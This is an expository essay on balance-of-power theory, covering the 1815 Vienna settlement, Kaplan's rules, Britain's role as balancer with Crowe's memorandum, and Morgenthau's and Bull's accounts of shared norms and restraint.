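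The Duke of Wellington thought a harsh peace would do worse than the mild one, even though the French had rallied to Napoleon within a year of it. If the allies took too much, he argued, peace would last only until France found a good opportunity to recover its losses, and the ceded land would be of little use against a national effort to regain it. The allies were lenient, but they also surrounded France with states meant to slow an attack until help came: an enlarged Dutch kingdom in the north with new fortresses, Prussia on the Rhine, larger German states, a neutral Switzerland, and a strengthened Sardinia in the south. They renewed the Chaumont alliance on the day they signed the second peace. Slantchev points out that welcoming a defeated France back had not been enough to contain it after the Peace of Utrecht in 1713. Because the leniency of 1815 came with a credible threat, it is hard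 to know how much the leniency achieved by itself.

Sparing France was not much of a sacrifice for Britain and Austria, because a strong France was useful to them. Prussia wanted to take Alsace and Lorraine, and Russia tried to dictate to the government in Paris. According to Slantchev, Castlereagh joined Metternich in resisting only when an understanding between Russia and France became a real possibility.

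### Vienna and the quarrel over Saxony

The great powers began to redraw the map of Europe at Vienna in the autumn of 1814. They set up a Statistical Committee to count the people in the available territories, since a larger population provided more soldiers and taxes. Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, complained that this "enumeration of souls" ignored the quality of the population, but the others rebuffed him. The powers also dismissed most old dynastic claims. The settlement left 38 of the more than 350 German states that had existed before Napoleon, although Napoleon had already abolished most of the others.

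Prussia's share shows what counting inhabitants missed. Prussia lost Polish lands with obedient serfs and gained Catholics on the Rhine who had lived under French rule for twenty years. Taylor, whom Slantchev quotes, called this a practical joke that the great powers had played on the weakest among them. Fifty years later the "useless" western provinces, with the coal of the Ruhr, were the basis of Prussian industry. A statesman following Gulick's rules in 1815 could have counted every inhabitant correctly and still misjudged the future distribution of power.

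The most dangerous dispute was again over Poland. Tsar Alexander wanted most of the Duchy of Warsaw, a state that Napoleon had created from Polish land. Prussia would give up its own claims there and take all of Saxony, whose king had been too slow to desert Napoleon. Austria feared both changes. Castlereagh protested that the tsar could not base his claim on conquest against the general sentiment of Europe. Alexander told Talleyrand, "I have two hundred thousand men in the Duchy of Warsaw", and invited the others to drive him out.

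By early December, Austria and Britain had given up on Poland. They then turned to Saxony, and on 3 January 1815 they signed a secret treaty with France, whose capital the allied armies had entered only nine months earlier. Each promised 150,000 men if any of the three was attacked. Alexander had what he wanted in Poland and did not want to risk it for Prussia, so he joined in pressing the Prussians. They backed down, to the disgust of their army, and settled for about half of Saxony and compensation on the Rhine. On 12 January the four allies and France held their first meeting as a Council of Five.

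Within a few weeks the ministers had changed partners, made an alliance, threatened war and compensated the loser. They had also found a use for the defeated enemy they had spared. These moves help explain why historians have treated the episode as a model of deliberate balancing. Slantchev names Gulick's book as the classic statement of the balance-of-power view of the settlement.

Yet the new alliance stopped Prussia, the weakest of the four victors, and left Russia with most of the land it had demanded. Slantchev's military data for 1816 suggest why.

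| Power | Men under arms, 1816 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 800,000 |
| Britain | 255,000 |
| Austria | 220,000 |
| France | 132,000 |
| Prussia | 130,000 |

Russia had more men than the other four powers combined, which had 737,000. Slantchev warns that the Russian army was less ready for war than its size suggests, and the figures leave out the British navy. Still, the powers were far from equal, and Russia came close to dictating the terms over Poland. If the statesmen of Vienna wanted no state to be preponderant, they fell short of that aim on land.

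Slantchev therefore denies that a balance of power explains the long peace that followed. He argues that the settlement was self-enforcing, meaning that no state could expect to do better by breaking it alone. Britain and Russia, the strongest powers, had got what they wanted and had no reason to challenge it. France and Prussia did have reasons, but any land they might seize mattered to enough other powers to provoke a damaging response. He cites a count by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti in which the great powers fought one another twenty times between 1715 and 1814, but only once in the decades after Vienna, in the Crimean War of 1853–56.

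Slantchev's account combines contrived and automatic balancing. He sees "nothing natural" about the arrangement. Ministers had to design the borders, and they had a rare chance to do so because Napoleon had erased so many of the old ones. Once the new borders were in place, however, each state needed only to follow its own interest, and he rejects the idea that the powers had to manage the system self-consciously. Schroeder's later work instead attributes the powers' restraint to changed norms. Slantchev replies that nobody has shown why the norms changed. His own account also has a weakness, since it is difficult to tell from Russia's actions whether it was satisfied or restrained. He tries to address this by showing that Russia had already secured its demands at Vienna.

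If Slantchev is right, deliberate balancing mostly means making one good settlement, after which Gulick's statesman can be somewhat less vigilant. But a settlement made for one distribution of power may not suit the next. The 1815 settlement had no way to adjust its borders as coal made Prussia stronger, and it did not cover the Ottoman lands, where Britain and Russia later came into conflict.

### Kaplan's six rules

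Morton Kaplan modeled the practice of balancing in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). His balance-of-power system has at least five "essential" actors, roughly the great powers, who follow six rules. These rules overlap with Gulick's means but permit much more greed.

| Kaplan's rule, in brief | Nearest of Gulick's means | Interest or sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight | Compensation | Interest |
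| Fight rather than miss a chance to increase your capabilities | None | Interest |
| Stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential actor | Moderation | Gives up spoils now for a possible ally later |
| Oppose any coalition or single actor that tends towards predominance | Vigilance, alliance, coalition | Interest for a state in danger; a burden if others could do the work |
| Constrain actors who subscribe to supranational organising principles | Intervention | The same |
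| Let defeated essential actors back in as partners, or promote a lesser actor to take their place | Moderation, mobility | Gives up revenge and lasting advantage |

The rules about increasing capabilities need no explanation beyond self-interest. States following them would also have had reason to partition Poland, since the partitions enlarged three essential actors and eliminated only an inessential one. In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, a 1958 review of Kaplan's book, the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote that eighteenth-century Poland "clearly did not make the club" and complained that Kaplan had not explained how an actor becomes essential. The omission matters because if a state counts as essential only when the others refrain from destroying it, nobody can ever break the rule against destroying essential actors.

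The rules of restraint are harder to derive from self-interest. Suppose that B, with a strength of 25, can take 5 from a beaten rival. If it holds back, it keeps 25 for certain. If it takes the 5, it will have 30, but with probability q it will later face a stronger enemy without the rival's help and lose everything. Its expected strength is then 30(1 − q), which is less than 25 when q is greater than 1/6. So a middling power among dangerous neighbours has a selfish reason to spare its rival. A power that expects to dominate will think q is close to zero, so restraint is a sacrifice for it, even though it is the state that most needs restraining.

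Opposing a predominant power raises the older problem of buck-passing, since each state can have a reason to break rules that would benefit every state if all obeyed them.

Kaplan acknowledged that much of this was unproven. In his 1961 article, he describes a choice much like B's, between limiting gains to preserve future alliances and grabbing as much as possible now. He concedes that no game model had yet shown his rules to be the best strategy, and that working through the possibilities on a computer had proved too complex. He had designed a simplified game for human players with Arthur Burns and Richard Quandt, but they had not yet used it systematically. It was possible that no best strategy existed. States might then keep balancing out of habit, or because they wrongly believed it was optimal and nobody had tested the belief.

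Boulding had also asked how the rules come to be accepted, which is close to Waltz's objection that whatever makes states obey such rules is the real explanation of the balance. Kaplan didn't settle this, but he asked whether a system of "power-mad" dictatorships would rationally have to adopt the rules. They would readily adopt the rules about growing stronger, and they would probably resist a rival who was about to dominate them. But each would spare that rival after its defeat only if it thought it might one day need the rival's help, and a ruler who expects to win outright has no reason to think that.

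## The balancer's role and its critics

Kaplan's rules fail if several great powers ignore the ones about restraint. In the semi-automatic account, only the balancer needs a policy of balance, and the two rival sides can be as greedy as they like.

In *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau compared the balance of power to a pair of scales and also called the balancer its "holder". The holder adds its weight to the lighter side whatever the quarrel is about, so in a fairly short time it may be the friend and then the enemy of every great power. It avoids permanent alliances, and once neither side can dominate, it withdraws and waits.

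Both sides want the help of the power holding the balance, so it can demand a lot in return. Morgenthau thought the holder could set conditions for joining a side, or for accepting a peace settlement, that would protect the balance. It could also use its position to gain advantages unrelated to the balance. Such a power makes few lasting friends. Britain, his main example, became "perfidious Albion" to governments that had failed to win its support, or had given something in return for it and then lost it.

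### What the role requires

For a long time nobody studied the balancer separately. In *The place of the balancer in balance of power theory*, Sheehan (1989) noted that even writers who considered the role critical gave it only a few paragraphs. He pieced the strategy together from analysts' remarks over three centuries. Morgenthau's examples of success and failure suggest four requirements.

The balancer needs enough power to decide the contest. Italy tried to play this role before the First World War, when it was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but also made a secret agreement with France. Morgenthau judged that Italy was too weak for the role, so it received the same moral condemnation as Britain but not the same respect.

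The balancer also needs to be safe from both sides. A state that a neighbour can easily invade has to choose its allies for protection and may have to join the stronger side. Britain had the Channel and its navy. Venice, the only other state that Morgenthau thought had succeeded in the role, had its lagoon, though this did not protect its possessions on the Italian mainland.

The balancer must be free to change partners, which rules out binding or sentimental alliances. Sheehan quotes William of Orange, the Dutch leader and later King William III of England. In 1675, while fighting France alongside Habsburg Spain, William declared that if the Habsburgs became the aggressors he would be "as much a Frenchman as I am now a Spaniard". The English politician Lord Bolingbroke later wrote that "pique must have no more place than affection" in choosing allies.

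Finally, the balancer must have no wish to dominate the states it is balancing. Louis XIV's France also aspired to be the arbiter of Europe, but Morgenthau thought it was too deeply involved in the continental struggle. Its neighbours could hardly trust it as an arbiter when it was the leading contender.

### An illustration with three powers

Suppose A and B are rival powers with weights of 45 each, C is a third power with a weight of 10, and any coalition with more than half of the total weight wins. Any two of the three form a majority, so A needs C's help as much as it needs B's, even though C has much less weight than B.

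The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 to measure voting power, makes this precise. Powers join a coalition one at a time, and a power's index is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Three powers can join in six orders. With weights of 45, 45 and 10, the second to join always completes a winning coalition. Each power comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third.

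| Weights of A, B and C | Coalitions that win | Index of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 10 | Any two | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 40, 10 | A with either of the others | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 55, 35, 10 | A alone | 1, 0, 0 |

C can put the weaker rival ahead only if C's weight is greater than the gap between the rivals. The same limit would apply to humans trying to hold the balance among AI factions. Suppose C has a weight of 10 and A and B start out equal. If A takes territory worth 5 from B, the gap grows to 10, and B and C together can only produce a deadlock, although that would be enough to stop A from dictating to them. If A takes another 5, it outweighs B and C combined, and C's choice no longer matters. A light balancer therefore has to act early, perhaps before anyone can be sure that A is dangerous. A heavier one could wait longer, but with weights of 35, 35 and 30, A and B might reasonably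 wonder whether C was the real threat.

The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, which ignores the rivals' feelings about each other. If A and B will never cooperate, every winning coalition must include C, and C's bargaining position is much stronger than an index of one third suggests. If A and B reconcile, together they have 90 against C's 10. Venice faced a combination of rivals like this in 1508, when France, the Habsburg emperor, the pope and the king of Aragon formed the League of Cambrai to divide its mainland territory. The French destroyed much of the Venetian army the next year, and Venice survived largely because the league broke up.

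A balancer therefore benefits when its neighbours stay enemies, which gives it a motive to keep them quarrelling. It also has to know when to stop helping. If C helps B defeat A and B then absorbs A, B will have 90. To prevent this, C has to leave the war before B has won everything, and B will probably call that a betrayal.

### Britain's record before Napoleon

Morgenthau traced England's role as balancer to Henry VIII, whose motto was supposedly that whoever he supported would prevail. Henry did change sides often. He fought France from 1512 to 1514, then made peace and married his sister to the French king. In 1521 he agreed to join the Habsburg emperor Charles V in another war against France.

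Henry changed sides as a balancer would, but his reaction to the emperor's greatest victory makes him look less like one. In February 1525, Charles's army captured the French king, Francis I, at Pavia in northern Italy. A balancer would have joined the weaker side, France, but Henry proposed that he and Charles invade France and divide it, with Henry taking the French crown. He came to terms with France only after Charles showed no interest and English taxpayers resisted paying for an invasion. In 1543 he allied with Charles again, and the next year he captured Boulogne.

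Later rulers were no more consistent. Elizabeth I sent troops in 1585 to help the Dutch against Spain, then the leading power in Europe. Charles II took money from Louis XIV and in 1672 joined the French attack on the Dutch. England became a regular member of coalitions against France only after William III took the English throne in 1689.

The War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14) is a much better example of the role. Britain and its allies fought to keep Louis XIV's family from controlling both France and Spain, and they wanted to give Spain to an Austrian archduke, Charles. Charles inherited the Austrian lands in 1711, when his elder brother died. An allied victory would now have united Austria and Spain under one ruler, as in Henry VIII's time. In 1712 British ministers secretly ordered their general to avoid battle, and the following year they made peace at Utrecht.

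Britain left the War of the Spanish Succession when its own side threatened to become too strong, as the theory requires. But its ministers were tired of the war and had opened secret talks with France before the death of the archduke's brother created the danger of a new Habsburg empire. That danger gave them a good reason for a withdrawal they already wanted. Britain also took Gibraltar, Minorca and a contract to supply slaves to Spanish America.

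Britain was allied with France from 1716 to 1731, then supported Austria in the 1740s and Prussia from 1756. It later paid for much of the resistance to Napoleon and helped spare France a harsh settlement at the Congress of Vienna.

### The nineteenth century and Crowe's memorandum

Between 1815 and 1900 Britain fought another great power only once, when it joined France against Russia in the Crimean War. It stayed out when Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, though in the second war it got both sides to promise to respect Belgian neutrality. Prussia's victories led to a united Germany that soon became the strongest state on the continent. A strict balancer would have tried to prevent this, although in 1870 many people in Britain still thought France was the greater danger.

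Taylor most admired the balance of the decades that followed, when Britain was mostly outside the continental alliances. If he was right that the continental powers' quarrels with one another kept them in balance, then five powers can stay balanced for decades with little help from a balancer. The possibility of British intervention may have restrained the others, but that is hard to test.

By the early twentieth century Germany was building a battle fleet, and British officials disagreed about how worried they should be. Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office, wrote the most famous official statement of the balancer's role in his *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907). He called it almost a truism that England kept the balance by throwing its weight "now in this scale and now in that", always against the strongest state or group.

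Crowe argued that geography left Britain little choice. It was an island with a large empire and imported much of its food, so it needed to be supreme at sea. But naval supremacy made Britain in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast, so other states would naturally fear and envy it. Britain could not survive a general coalition against it, and to avoid one it had to align its policy with what most other nations wanted. They wanted independence above all, so Britain had to oppose any country that threatened the independence of others. They also wanted to trade freely, and Crowe thought they would tolerate British naval supremacy more easily if Britain kept its own markets open.

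This is a good argument that a selfish Britain would often have reason to act as a balancer. Crowe went further and wrote that Britain's opposition to any would-be dictator of Europe was almost a "law of nature". If that were true, ministers would have had little need for his memorandum. Morgenthau's "iron law" has the same weakness. Francis Bertie, another Foreign Office official, had claimed less than Crowe a few years earlier, hoping only that Britain would keep holding the balance between the two continental alliances.

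Crowe's account of the previous three years also shows how easily a balancer can lose its freedom. In 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in the Entente, an agreement that did not commit Britain to fight for France. In 1905 Germany threatened France over Morocco, hoping to break up the new friendship. The French asked for an armed alliance in case of a German attack. Britain declined, but it warned Germany that the British public would almost certainly demand intervention if Germany forced a quarrel on France over the agreement.

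Crowe wrote that by the end of the crisis, a settlement of particular differences had acquired an element of common resistance to outside aggression. Britain still had no alliance with France, but joining Germany had become very hard to imagine. Because Britain had made no firm promise, German leaders could still hope that Britain would stay neutral, as they did in July 1914. A balancer that avoids firm commitments may therefore fail to deter an attack that it later has to fight.

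### Whether Britain wanted a balance

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski rejected this account entirely in his textbook *World Politics*. A balancer is supposed to differ from other states in caring about the balance itself, but Organski thought Britain had served only its own interests, like every other state. He also denied that a balance explained the long nineteenth-century peace, which he attributed to the superior power of Britain and France.

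Crowe could have accepted much of the first objection. He claimed only that Britain needed other nations to be independent, not that it was generous. Self-interest may also be more reliable than generosity, because a government is more likely to keep up a policy it needs. But if Britain acted purely for its own safety, the result was closer to an automatic balance than a contrived one. Organski's objection therefore weakens the idea of a special balancing state more than it weakens the idea that balances form.

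To answer him, a historian has to establish what British ministers were trying to do. In *The Sincerity of the British Commitment to the Maintenance of the Balance*, Sheehan (2004) examined pamphlets, diplomatic letters and the record of British policy from 1714 to 1763. He concluded that the policy was far from altruistic but the commitment to it was sincere. The government believed that supporting the balance also served the national interest. Many people in Britain criticised the policy, but in Sheehan's account nobody doubted that the government was pursuing it.

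Critics in Parliament complained about the cost of foreign wars and of subsidies to allies. Tories generally preferred to rely on the navy and distrusted a standing army. The complaint about Hanover, the German state that Britain's kings had also ruled since 1714, came closest to a charge of insincerity. In 1742 William Pitt attacked a plan to pay for Hanoverian troops, saying that the government treated Britain "only as a province to a despicable electorate". On this view, talk of the balance was an excuse for making British taxpayers defend the king's German lands.

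Pitt's later career supports Sheehan's view that the balance and the national interest went together. When he helped lead the government during the Seven Years' War (1756–63), he sent British troops and a great deal of money to Germany. He argued that fighting there tied down France while Britain conquered French colonies. The same policy could therefore protect Prussia from being overwhelmed and help Britain become the leading power in North America.

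Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of behaviour, arguing that all the major powers of the century wanted primacy and that any balance was unintended. After 1739, Britain tried to overturn the distribution of territory in America, India and the Caribbean, and from 1754 it sought to destroy France's position in North America and the Caribbean. In his view, lack of money restrained governments much more than any belief in balance did. Only Britain could raise enough to achieve its aims in the Seven Years' War, and it took on enormous debts to do so.

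Sofka and Sheehan disagree less about Britain than they first appear to. Sofka's British examples come from overseas, where Britain did want to be predominant. In Europe it had much less to gain from conquest and a great deal to fear from a single dominant power. British ministers could sincerely want a balance on the continent and supremacy everywhere else. They would then meet the requirement that a balancer not wish to dominate only if it applied to Europe alone.

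Official appeals to the balance do not show that a state was acting to preserve it. Sofka notes that nearly every important treaty after 1713 referred to the balance, including treaties signed by rulers who were planning to partition their neighbours. Andersen (2016), in *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, follows the phrase through political disputes from the mid-seventeenth century, starting in England. He finds that claims about shifts in the balance depended more on how people used the phrase than on any assessment of power alone. This is a problem for the balancer's role, because the balancer decides for itself which side is weaker and has its own interests in the answer.

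### Who restrains the balancer

Morgenthau compares the balance of power to a pair of scales, which weigh the two sides but not the holder. If the holder becomes the strongest state, it can hardly restore the balance by joining a side against itself.

Crowe answered that the other powers would combine against Britain, and that fear of this would keep it well behaved. They had already done so once, after Britain took most of France's empire in North America in the Seven Years' War. When Britain's American colonies rebelled, France, Spain and the Dutch all joined the war against it, and no great power came to its aid. Campbell and Burns treat this coalition as an example of the balance of power at work. They add that many Americans had wanted independence partly to avoid being a weight in the British scale.

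The coalition cost Britain the thirteen colonies. But it took a colonial revolt to bring the coalition together, fifteen years after Britain's great victory, and British naval power soon recovered. Fear of such a coalition is therefore a real but slow restraint. It also depends on how other countries see the balancer, which balancers may judge poorly. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, answered Crowe's memorandum in 1907 with a defence of Germany. He wrote that to foreigners the British Empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream.

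Parliament could also restrain the balancer. In 1791 the younger William Pitt prepared to threaten Russia with war unless it returned Ochakov, a fortress near the Black Sea, to the Ottoman Empire. Edmund Burke objected that he had never before heard anyone count the Ottomans as part of the European balance. Pitt still had a majority, but support for the plan was so weak that he dropped it, and Russia kept the fortress. A parliament may not know at the time whether a war proposed in the name of the balance is necessary, so its power to stop unnecessary wars can also lead it to stop a necessary one.

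### The end of the role

After the First World War, Britain's past as a balancer became controversial at home. Roi and McKercher, in *'Ideal' and 'Punch-Bag'*, describe two views that influenced policymakers, both based on simplistic history. Some associated the balance of power with the discredited diplomacy before the war. Others admired it as Britain's traditional way of keeping any one state from dominating Europe. Winston Churchill took the second view in 1936, when he argued that Britain had opposed the strongest continental power for four hundred years and should now oppose Germany. Britain eventually did so, but it was not strong enough to prevent the fall of France in 1940, and defeating Germany took the Soviet Union and the United States.

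Morgenthau concluded that by 1945 the role of balancer had vanished. Britain had lost its naval supremacy, and aircraft had made the island vulnerable. Its crowded cities and industries, so close to the continent, had become a liability. The United States and the Soviet Union were each so much stronger than any other state that no third power could decide the contest between them.

This last claim needs a qualification, because a much weaker state can tip the scale if the gap between its rivals is small enough. In the three-power example, C's weight of 10 is decisive when its rivals have 45 each. Two superpowers could in principle be close enough for this to happen, but nobody could measure their power that precisely, and in the late 1940s the American economy was several times larger than the Soviet one.

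General de Gaulle suggested in 1946 that a united Western Europe could take over Britain's old role as balancer. Morgenthau's argument against this from Europe's position was stronger than the one about its weight. Britain had been able to hold the balance because it was some distance from the main conflicts, had no vital stake in most of them, and could satisfy its ambitions overseas. Western Europe lay between the superpowers and was one of the main prizes they were competing for.

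China later came closer to the role of balancer. After fighting Soviet troops on its border in 1969, it moved towards the United States, and both superpowers had to take its choice into account. But China turned to the Americans because it feared a Soviet attack, so it had little of the detachment that Morgenthau expected of a holder of the balance.

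## Shared norms and self-restraint in Morgenthau and Bull

In *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau concluded that the balance of power had worked in the past because rulers shared moral standards that limited what they would do to one another, even when they were strong enough to do more. He did not think that alliances, armaments and the occasional balancer had kept Europe's states independent by themselves. He ended his account of the balance of power with a chapter on its weaknesses, arguing that the balance was uncertain, unreal and inadequate.

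### Three weaknesses of the balance

Statesmen cannot measure a state's power directly. The negotiators at Vienna could count inhabitants, but power also depends on morale, national character and the quality of a government, which nobody can count. In 1756 Prussia, with about four million people, faced Austria, France and Russia together, yet it survived seven years of war. Alliances add to the uncertainty. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but it stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the other side the next year. Morgenthau called any assessment of the balance "a series of guesses", and Little notes that he thought people could check these guesses only in retrospect.

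This uncertainty makes the balance unreal, in Morgenthau's sense, because each state seeks superiority as a margin of safety and they cannot all have it. If states A and B each have 100 units of military strength, and each fears that the other is 20 per cent stronger than it looks, A will want 120 units to be safe. B will then want 144, and A will want 173. No pair of numbers can satisfy both, because each would have to be at least 1.2 times the other.

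If neither can afford more than 150 units, both will stop there. They will be equal, as they were at the start, but at 50 percent higher cost, and neither will feel safe. The race could also end earlier if one side attacked before the other pulled ahead, which is why Morgenthau considered preventive war a natural product of the balance. The only other way out is for both to accept a smaller margin than they would like.

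Morgenthau thought that self-restraint among states had kept the European balance tolerable. If states relied only on power to check power, he wrote, the result would be "crude and unreliable". He called the balance inadequate because it could restrain rival states from outside only after they had restrained themselves by accepting it as "the common framework of their endeavours".

Morgenthau's evidence came largely from eighteenth-century writers who described Europe as a single community. Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome, called it one great republic, whose wars were "temperate and undecisive contests". Such passages show that educated Europeans believed in a common civilisation, but they are weaker evidence that the belief restrained anyone. Gibbon published his remarks in 1781, when Britain was at war with France, Spain and the Dutch, and he did not foresee that European wars would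 stop being temperate within about a dozen years.

### How the consensus worked

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a small number of families ruled most of Europe. Their members married one another, spoke French and shared tastes, manners and a Christian upbringing. According to Morgenthau, an Austrian ambassador felt more at home at the court of Versailles than among ordinary Austrians. Diplomats and officers worked for a ruler more than for a nation, and quite a few left one ruler to serve another.

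Diplomats also took money from foreign courts. Governments normally rewarded each other's negotiators when they concluded a treaty. Morgenthau reports that in 1801 the margrave of Baden planned to give Talleyrand 100,000 francs, then raised the sum to 150,000 on learning that Prussia had given him 100,000 in cash and a valuable snuffbox. Morgenthau saw a useful side to what a modern reader would call bribery, because a diplomat who would be paid for an agreement had a reason to reach one and was unlikely to let a quarrel over a province become a fight to the death.

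The moral part of the consensus depended on individuals. Rulers believed that natural law, which they traced to God, bound them personally. A king who broke its rules damaged his honour among people whose opinion he cared about, many of them his relatives. Morgenthau thought this sense of personal responsibility made the rules effective.

Morgenthau wrote that princes deserted their allies whenever the balance seemed to require it, and that what looks like treachery to us was at the time an elegant manoeuvre within the rules of the game. Little points out that this is hard to reconcile with the importance Morgenthau attached to morality, and that Morgenthau never spelled out the rules. They may have governed ends more than means, so that a prince could desert an ally in the middle of a war but should not try to abolish a fellow prince's state.

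If a rule like this ensured that the loser would lose a province at worst, A and B could each live with a smaller margin of safety, and the race between them might stop at 110 instead of 150. The standards could have this effect without making anyone generous, as long as they made a mistake less harmful and everyone believed that they did.

Morgenthau took an example of restraint from the historian Arnold Toynbee. In 1783 a large coalition had defeated Britain in the American war, yet it did not try to crush Britain by, for instance, taking Canada. Strategic calculation explains this outcome about as well as conscience does. France had already renounced any claim to Canada in its 1778 treaty with the Americans, and its foreign minister, Vergennes, preferred to leave Britain there so that the United States would still need France. The British navy had also won a major battle in the Caribbean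 in 1782, so the coalition was in no position to dictate terms.

### Nationalism and the end of the consensus

Morgenthau dated the decline from the French Revolution. Under the old order the state had been something like a family estate, and foreign policy served the dynasty. The Revolution made the state belong to the nation. Neither the revolutionary leaders nor Napoleon felt obliged to preserve an equilibrium among dynasties, and the old rules collapsed.

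The victors at Vienna restored some of them, and aristocrats kept running foreign policy in most countries until almost the end of the nineteenth century. But Morgenthau thought that only a "feeble echo" of the earlier consensus survived, helped by the humanitarian spirit of the time and by businessmen who disliked war because it upset their calculations. Democracy weakened it further. An elected minister answers to voters at home and may be out of office in a year, so he has little reason to care what a foreign court thinks of his honour. Nor can anyone shame an electorate as one monarch could shame another.

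Nineteenth-century nationalism could coexist with restraint, because someone who believes that every nation should have its own state can hardly object to other nations existing. In Morgenthau's view, nationalism became more dangerous after the First World War, when nations claimed that their own values were valid for everyone and that they had a right to impose them. He compared the result to the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), which he thought was exceptionally ferocious because each religious party wanted to make its own code universal. The United States and the Soviet Union had no common standards to appeal to, so only fear and force were left to restrain them.

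To show the difference, Morgenthau compared two German leaders who faced the same problem, the danger of enemies to the east and west. Bismarck met it with alliances and limited wars, and took for granted that France and Russia would continue to exist. Hitler tried to remove the problem by destroying the peoples who posed it. The contrast mainly shows that Hitler was unrestrained, not that the shared standards of the eighteenth century had restrained Bismarck, who was born in 1815.

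Morgenthau also gave a more material explanation for the nineteenth century's relative calm. The European powers could settle their disputes with land in Africa and Asia, which he called "empty spaces", although he admitted that the land belonged to other people. As this land ran out, compromise became harder. If this is right, some of the apparent moral restraint within Europe came from the powers having somewhere else to expand.

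The first partition of Poland is harder to fit into Morgenthau's account. He held that the balance had preserved every member of the European system between 1648 and 1772, and he treated the partition as a violation of its rules that ended its classic period. The partition came seventeen years before the French Revolution, and the monarchs who carried it out belonged to the cosmopolitan society that was supposed to prevent such acts. Frederick and Maria Theresa were hereditary rulers, and Catherine was born a German princess. Little finds no real explanation in Morgenthau beyond the suggestion that Russia's rise had created a separate balance in eastern Europe, where the western powers did not interfere.

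### Little's two dynamics

Little argues that many of the contradictions critics such as Tucker and Claude found in Morgenthau disappear once readers separate two processes that Morgenthau conflated.

The first process is a mechanical race for a margin of safety. It may produce an unintended balance, but an unstable and dangerous one. It is as old as politics, and Morgenthau found it in Asia, Africa and America as well as Europe. The second process is social: rulers who see themselves as members of one community deliberately limit their demands, adjust their alliances and negotiate settlements that leave their rivals in existence. Morgenthau traced this process to sixteenth-century Europe, where people first began to theorise about the balance and base policies on it.

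The social process is clearest at peace conferences. In wartime each side tries to win, but when the fighting stops the powers have to agree on a distribution of territory that most of them can accept. Morgenthau compared such agreements to the founding of a constitutional government, which deliberately divides power so that no branch can abuse it.

On this reading, a balance of power always exists, but its character depends on how strong the social process is. Morgenthau expected moderation to reinforce itself. Each restrained settlement would strengthen the consensus, which would make the next settlement easier, until under normal conditions any attempt to overthrow the system would be hopeless. But normal conditions never lasted long enough for this to happen. The social process was strong after 1648, weakened after 1789 and had mostly disappeared by 1919.

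Little concedes that he has imposed this distinction on the text, because Morgenthau never drew it. It also leaves some difficulties unresolved. If uncertainty forces states to maximise their power, it should have done so in 1700 as much as in 1500 or 1950, since nobody had learned to measure power any better. Yet Morgenthau describes the wars after 1648 as a sport of kings, played for limited stakes by princes trying to keep two sets of alliances even. The end of the wars of religion explains why rulers stopped hating one another's beliefs, but Morgenthau also needs to explain why they stopped wanting the largest possible margin of power.

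### Bull's society of states

Morgenthau thought that only individuals could form a society. In his view, when the aristocrats who had made up European society lost power, nobody was left to be bound by its rules. But Bull thought that states themselves could be members of a society, and much of *The Anarchical Society* follows from that claim.

Bull began with the weaker idea of a system of states, which exists when two or more states have enough contact, and enough effect on one another's decisions, that each has to take the others into account. They need not share anything else. A society of states exists when a group of states, aware of common interests and values, regard themselves as bound by common rules and share in the working of common institutions. By an institution Bull meant a set of habits and practices directed at common goals, which need not be an organisation with a building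 and staff.

The Ottoman Empire shows the difference. For centuries it fought, traded and allied with Christian powers, so it was part of their system. France allied with it against the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century. But Burke was surprised in 1791 to hear anyone count it in the European balance, and the European states did not formally admit it to the benefits of their public law until 1856.

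A balance can exist in a system that is not a society. It may be fortuitous, or one state may contrive it by opposing a dangerous neighbour. In a society, the balance can become a shared aim. Each state must then accept a responsibility not to upset the balance itself, as well as stop others from becoming preponderant. Bull thought this idea emerged in the coalitions against Louis XIV and came to fruition in the settlement of Utrecht in 1713, which named a just balance of power as a foundation of peace.

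The same settlement shows how hard it is to recognise self-restraint. Louis XIV's grandson kept the throne of Spain as Philip V and gave up his claim to the throne of France, so that one king would never rule both countries. He accepted this limit for the sake of the European balance, but also to keep Spain, after a long war against a coalition that would not have made peace on other terms.

Bull can accept the objection that states restrain themselves only when others would punish them for not doing so. The middling power in the earlier example has a strength of 25 and can take 5 more from a beaten rival, at the risk of losing everything later. If the risk is 10 per cent, taking the land gives it an expected strength of 27, so it will take the land. But if all the other states regard such seizures as a breach of common rules, they may be readier to combine against a state that makes them.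 If this raises the risk to 20 per cent, the expected strength falls to 24 and the state does better to hold back. A norm can therefore restrain a selfish state through the expectations of its neighbours, but it will do much less to restrain a state so strong that it has no reason to fear them.

Bull also saw that the institutions of international society could conflict. International law forbids a state to attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour is growing stronger, but preserving the balance of power may require such an attack. A government may therefore have to break the law to maintain the balance on which, in Bull's view, the law depends. The state it attacks will see it much as it would any other aggressor.

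Bull's account has an advantage over Morgenthau's in that it does not depend on aristocrats, but he did not think that any collection of states could form a society. The historical examples all rested on some common culture, which made communication easier and reinforced the sense of common interests. In the 1970s, a balance existed among the United States, the Soviet Union, China and others, even though Bull found no general agreement that maintaining it was a common objective. So for Bull, shared norms made some balances more dependable than others, but a balance could arise without them, as he had already argued in denying that balances are inevitable.

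### Ambition without money

If Sofka is right that the great powers of the eighteenth century wanted primacy and lacked only the money to achieve it, Morgenthau's golden age had little or no moral consensus.

Sofka argues that a balance of power can guide policy only if states accept an existing order that policy is meant to preserve, and he finds that every major power rejected the existing order at some point after 1713. Such a balance also requires rulers to limit their own aims, but he finds plans for destroying opponents throughout the century. For example, Austria and Spain considered annexing parts of France in 1725, France supported uprisings in Scotland in 1715 and 1745, and Russia and Prussia repeatedly considered dividing Sweden as well as Poland.

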